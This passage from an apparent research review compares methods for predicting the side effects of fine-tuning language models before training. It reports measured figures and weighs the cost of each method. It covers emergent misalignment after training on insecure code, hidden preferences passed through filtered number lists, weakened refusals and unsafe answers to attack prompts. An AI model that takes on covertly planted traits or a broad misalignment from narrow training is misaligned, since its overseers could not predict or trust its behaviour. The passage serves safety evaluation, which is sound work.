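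Within each dataset, the forecast for individual prompts had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the later change in the margin, even after 375 training steps. But most of this correlation came from identifying prompts whose margins move easily under any training. When another model judged the fine-tuned models' written answers, 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the usual order. The gradient forecast predicted changes in log-probability, but not which dataset would produce worse answers.

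### Simulating a dataset's effect

*From Data to Behavior* uses activations to imitate the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights. Its method has four steps:

1. Run the starting model on the training examples and record the activations at the last token of each.
2. Average these activations separately for each layer.
3. Ask the starting model test questions while adding the averages, multiplied by a number α, to its activations.
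4. Count how often the unwanted behavior appears in the answers.

Most of the tests concerned hidden preferences. For example, a model instructed to love pandas continued lists of numbers. People and language models then removed any output visibly connected to pandas. Fine-tuning another model on the remaining lists still made it more likely to name the panda as its favorite animal. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target, in percent.

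| Target | Starting model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four targets, though it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. It predicted the wrong direction for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from something the two datasets shared. The earlier example of a 23.2% forecast against an actual 63.4% also concerned pandas, but in the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

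The choice of α is a serious problem for using the method before training. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8. The main text describes keeping the value that best matches the outcome, while an appendix describes keeping the largest value at which the model still writes coherently. A developer could follow the second rule before training, but the first requires knowing the outcome. A larger α wouldn't have fixed the Reagan forecast. In a test with 32 training examples, the forecast rose from 18.8% at α = 1 to 21.4% at α = 2, then fell to 3.2% at α = 3 as the model's answers broke down.

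The safety forecasts are also hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts. Training on harmless instructions about safety topics raised this to 41.85%. The method forecast 47.25% when it added the dataset's averages with α = 2, but subtracting them with α = −2 gave 48.00%. Since both made the model less safe, the change may come from disturbing its activations rather than from anything specific to the data. The method did better on instructions with no safety topics, where adding the averages raised the rate to 52.10% and subtracting them left it almost unchanged. Training on those instructions produced a rate of 44.85%.

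The savings in computing time were even larger for Gemma 3 12B than in the earlier Qwen3-14B case. The panda forecast took 708 seconds and LoRA fine-tuning took 7,371.

### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Zhang and colleagues asked why a misaligned model answers some questions much more harmfully than others. They recorded the activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on test questions before narrow fine-tuning and measured how strongly each question's activations pointed along each of 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression to predict from these measurements how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, on a scale from 0 to 100.

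On held-out questions, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores (R²). It did better for models trained on risky financial advice than for those trained on insecure code. Its typical error was about 16 to 21 points, compared with about 24 to 26 points for always guessing the average score. Some of this improvement may come from information about a question's topic, which activations contain, since training on bad advice may damage answers on some topics more than others.

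The activations come from before training, but fitting the regression's coefficients also requires scores from the fine-tuned model, which a developer with a new dataset does not have. Reusing coefficients from an earlier run would work if fine-tuning always caused problems on the same questions. Some questions consistently got safer answers across Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned models, but the pattern also depended on the dataset. The regression could be more useful after a trial run, when a developer has tested the model on some questions and wants to choose which others to check.

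They also calculated, without using any outcomes, how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. At a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely the two kinds of prompt later shifted together, compared with 3% for random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%.

This prompt overlap resembles the h · h′ term in the single-layer example. It can indicate which questions training will affect, but the answers in the training data determine whether the effect is harmful. Combining it with projection difference would cover both similarities, though neither study tested this.

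### A model for scoring forecasts

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, without training it, so steering results can't show how well fine-tuning forecasts work. But *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026) tests its forecasts more thoroughly than most work on fine-tuning does.

The study covers 67 behaviors in three models. The researchers found a working steering direction for 47 to 52 of the behaviors, depending on the model. They applied each direction at five strengths and had another model score the answers on all 67 behaviors. This produced a matrix with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect.

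Many effects were not mutual. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict these opposite signs because it is the same in both directions. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

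The same objection applies to gradient overlap, because the first-order rule is also symmetric. If fine-tuning also produces opposite effects in the two directions, the plain dot product must predict one of them incorrectly. Curvature and Adam can break the symmetry, but the plain dot product does not account for them.

The study's own forecaster is not symmetric, because it treats the two behaviors differently. It learns from ordinary text how activations at the steered layer relate to those a few layers later, and how to recognize each behavior at the later layer. It then estimates what the steering direction will become by that layer and which behaviors it will resemble. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, it predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

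It was worse at identifying the largest effects than a simple average of how much each behavior had changed under other steering directions. Jin and Ren found a similar result for forgetting.

Several parts of the design would also suit fine-tuning:

- The researchers held out each behavior in turn, so the forecaster couldn't learn from the effects it had to predict.
- They scored the size and the direction of effects separately.
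- They measured the matrix again with different prompts, which gave correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. Their forecasts had correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, so measurement noise can't account for most of the error.

Chen and colleagues' results give another reason to report scores separately for each type of failure. A forecast based only on how often each type had appeared in earlier runs had an AUC of 0.713 on their test set. But this forecast is the same for every dataset, so its AUC within a single type of failure was exactly 0.5. A version of their forecaster that also read the data and measured the starting model's behavior still had an AUC of 0.800 on this harder comparison. Evaluations of gradient forecasters should include the same breakdown, because a high overall AUC could come just from differences in how often each behavior changes.

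### Short trial runs

The simple baseline is to fine-tune a copy of the model for a limited number of steps and test its behavior before and after. A reasonable starting set of tests would cover the eight kinds of bad behavior that Domingues and colleagues measure, plus over-refusal and lost abilities. A second trial on harmless data would show how much the scores change from fine-tuning in general.

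A trial run includes the effects of Adam and curvature, and it measures the model's written answers directly. It also works on a closed model if the company offers fine-tuning. Strictly speaking, it forecasts only the full run, because a copy of the model has already had some of the training.

The main risk of a short trial run is that it ends before the side effect appears. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, an eight-step trial of DeepSeek-V3.1 would have been falsely reassuring. Early stopping uses the same delay to avoid the side effect.

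A developer could reduce this risk by extrapolating from several points in the trial. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that under full fine-tuning, a trait's rates inside and outside the training subject often have a straight-line relationship after a probit transformation, which converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

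Suppose that early in a trial, a model gives bad answers to 16% of medical questions and 2.3% of other questions, and that these rates later rise to 50% and 16%. If the relationship holds throughout the run, the rate on other questions should be about 50% when the medical rate reaches 84%. Extending the raw percentages in a straight line would give only 30%. The slope depends on which layers are trained. Misbehavior spread more when training changed only earlier layers than when it changed only deeper ones, so the trial should train the same layers as the full run.

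The training loss is also worth recording, because Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule hardly altered this relationship. On their larger sets of questions, no schedule scored more than about 5 points higher in alignment than another while also reaching a lower training loss.

*TuneAhead* (2026) shows that short trials can predict how well a model will learn its intended task. Across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs, a predictor using measurements from a 100-step trial did better than extrapolating early results or training a substitute model. Longer trials improved accuracy only slightly. The study didn't predict side effects and covered only LoRA. The researchers also warn that a very different starting model may need its own set of completed runs for calibration, and those runs may not be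 available in a new case.

Another option is to run the trial on a weaker model. Chen and colleagues gave three leading language models the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same dataset. The leading models' AUCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and the results from one weaker model provided most of the improvement.

Every panel leaves out behaviors that nobody thought to test. MNEME, Kassem and colleagues' method for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, could help find them. It passes about 200 million tokens of unrelated text through both versions, learns a shared set of features, and checks which have become stronger or weaker. Another language model then describes those features. Kassem and colleagues used MNEME on finished models, but a developer could apply it to a trial run and add tests for any unexpected changes.

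### Requirements, costs and results

The table compares the methods. The costs come from different models and equipment, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | What it needs besides the data | Reported cost | What it has predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient overlap | Model weights and examples of the other behavior | About an hour on eight processors for 939,343 examples, with a small model | Which examples weaken refusals; little about emergent misalignment |
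| Projection difference | Model weights and a trait direction | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples | Which examples strengthen a trait, best when they resemble the test questions |
| Simulation in *From Data to Behavior* | Model weights, test questions and a value for α | 449 to 708 seconds per dataset | Often the direction of a change, but not reliably its size |
| Regression of Zhang and colleagues | Model weights and scores from a fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning and testing at least one model | 22% to 52% of the variation between questions |
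| Reading the data, as in Chen and colleagues | Records of earlier fine-tuning runs and access to the starting model's answers | 154 earlier runs, reusable for new datasets | Whether a type of failure will increase (AUC 0.801) |
| Results from weaker models | Weaker models and behavior tests | At least one fine-tuning run | Whether a type of failure will increase (AUC 0.72 to 0.76) |
| Trial run on the same model | Permission to fine-tune, and behavior tests | Part of a full run, plus testing | Final task performance; side effects mostly untested |
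| MNEME | The fine-tuned model's weights | Processing 200 million tokens and training a feature model | Nothing before training; it finds changes afterwards |

Beating random guessing is too low a standard for gradient and activation methods if a short trial run takes about as long. In the panda test with Qwen3-14B, the forecast took 449 seconds, enough time to complete about 18% of the LoRA run, not counting behavior tests. The paper compared its method with keyword searches, a language model that read the data, and random changes to the activations, but not with a partial fine-tuning run.

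Chen and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to such a comparison. In it, language models made better forecasts by reading the data than by using results from weaker models. But the weaker models' results came from complete runs, and the forecasters had no fitted formula for combining the evidence. The benchmark doesn't include a short run on the target model, which could do better or worse.
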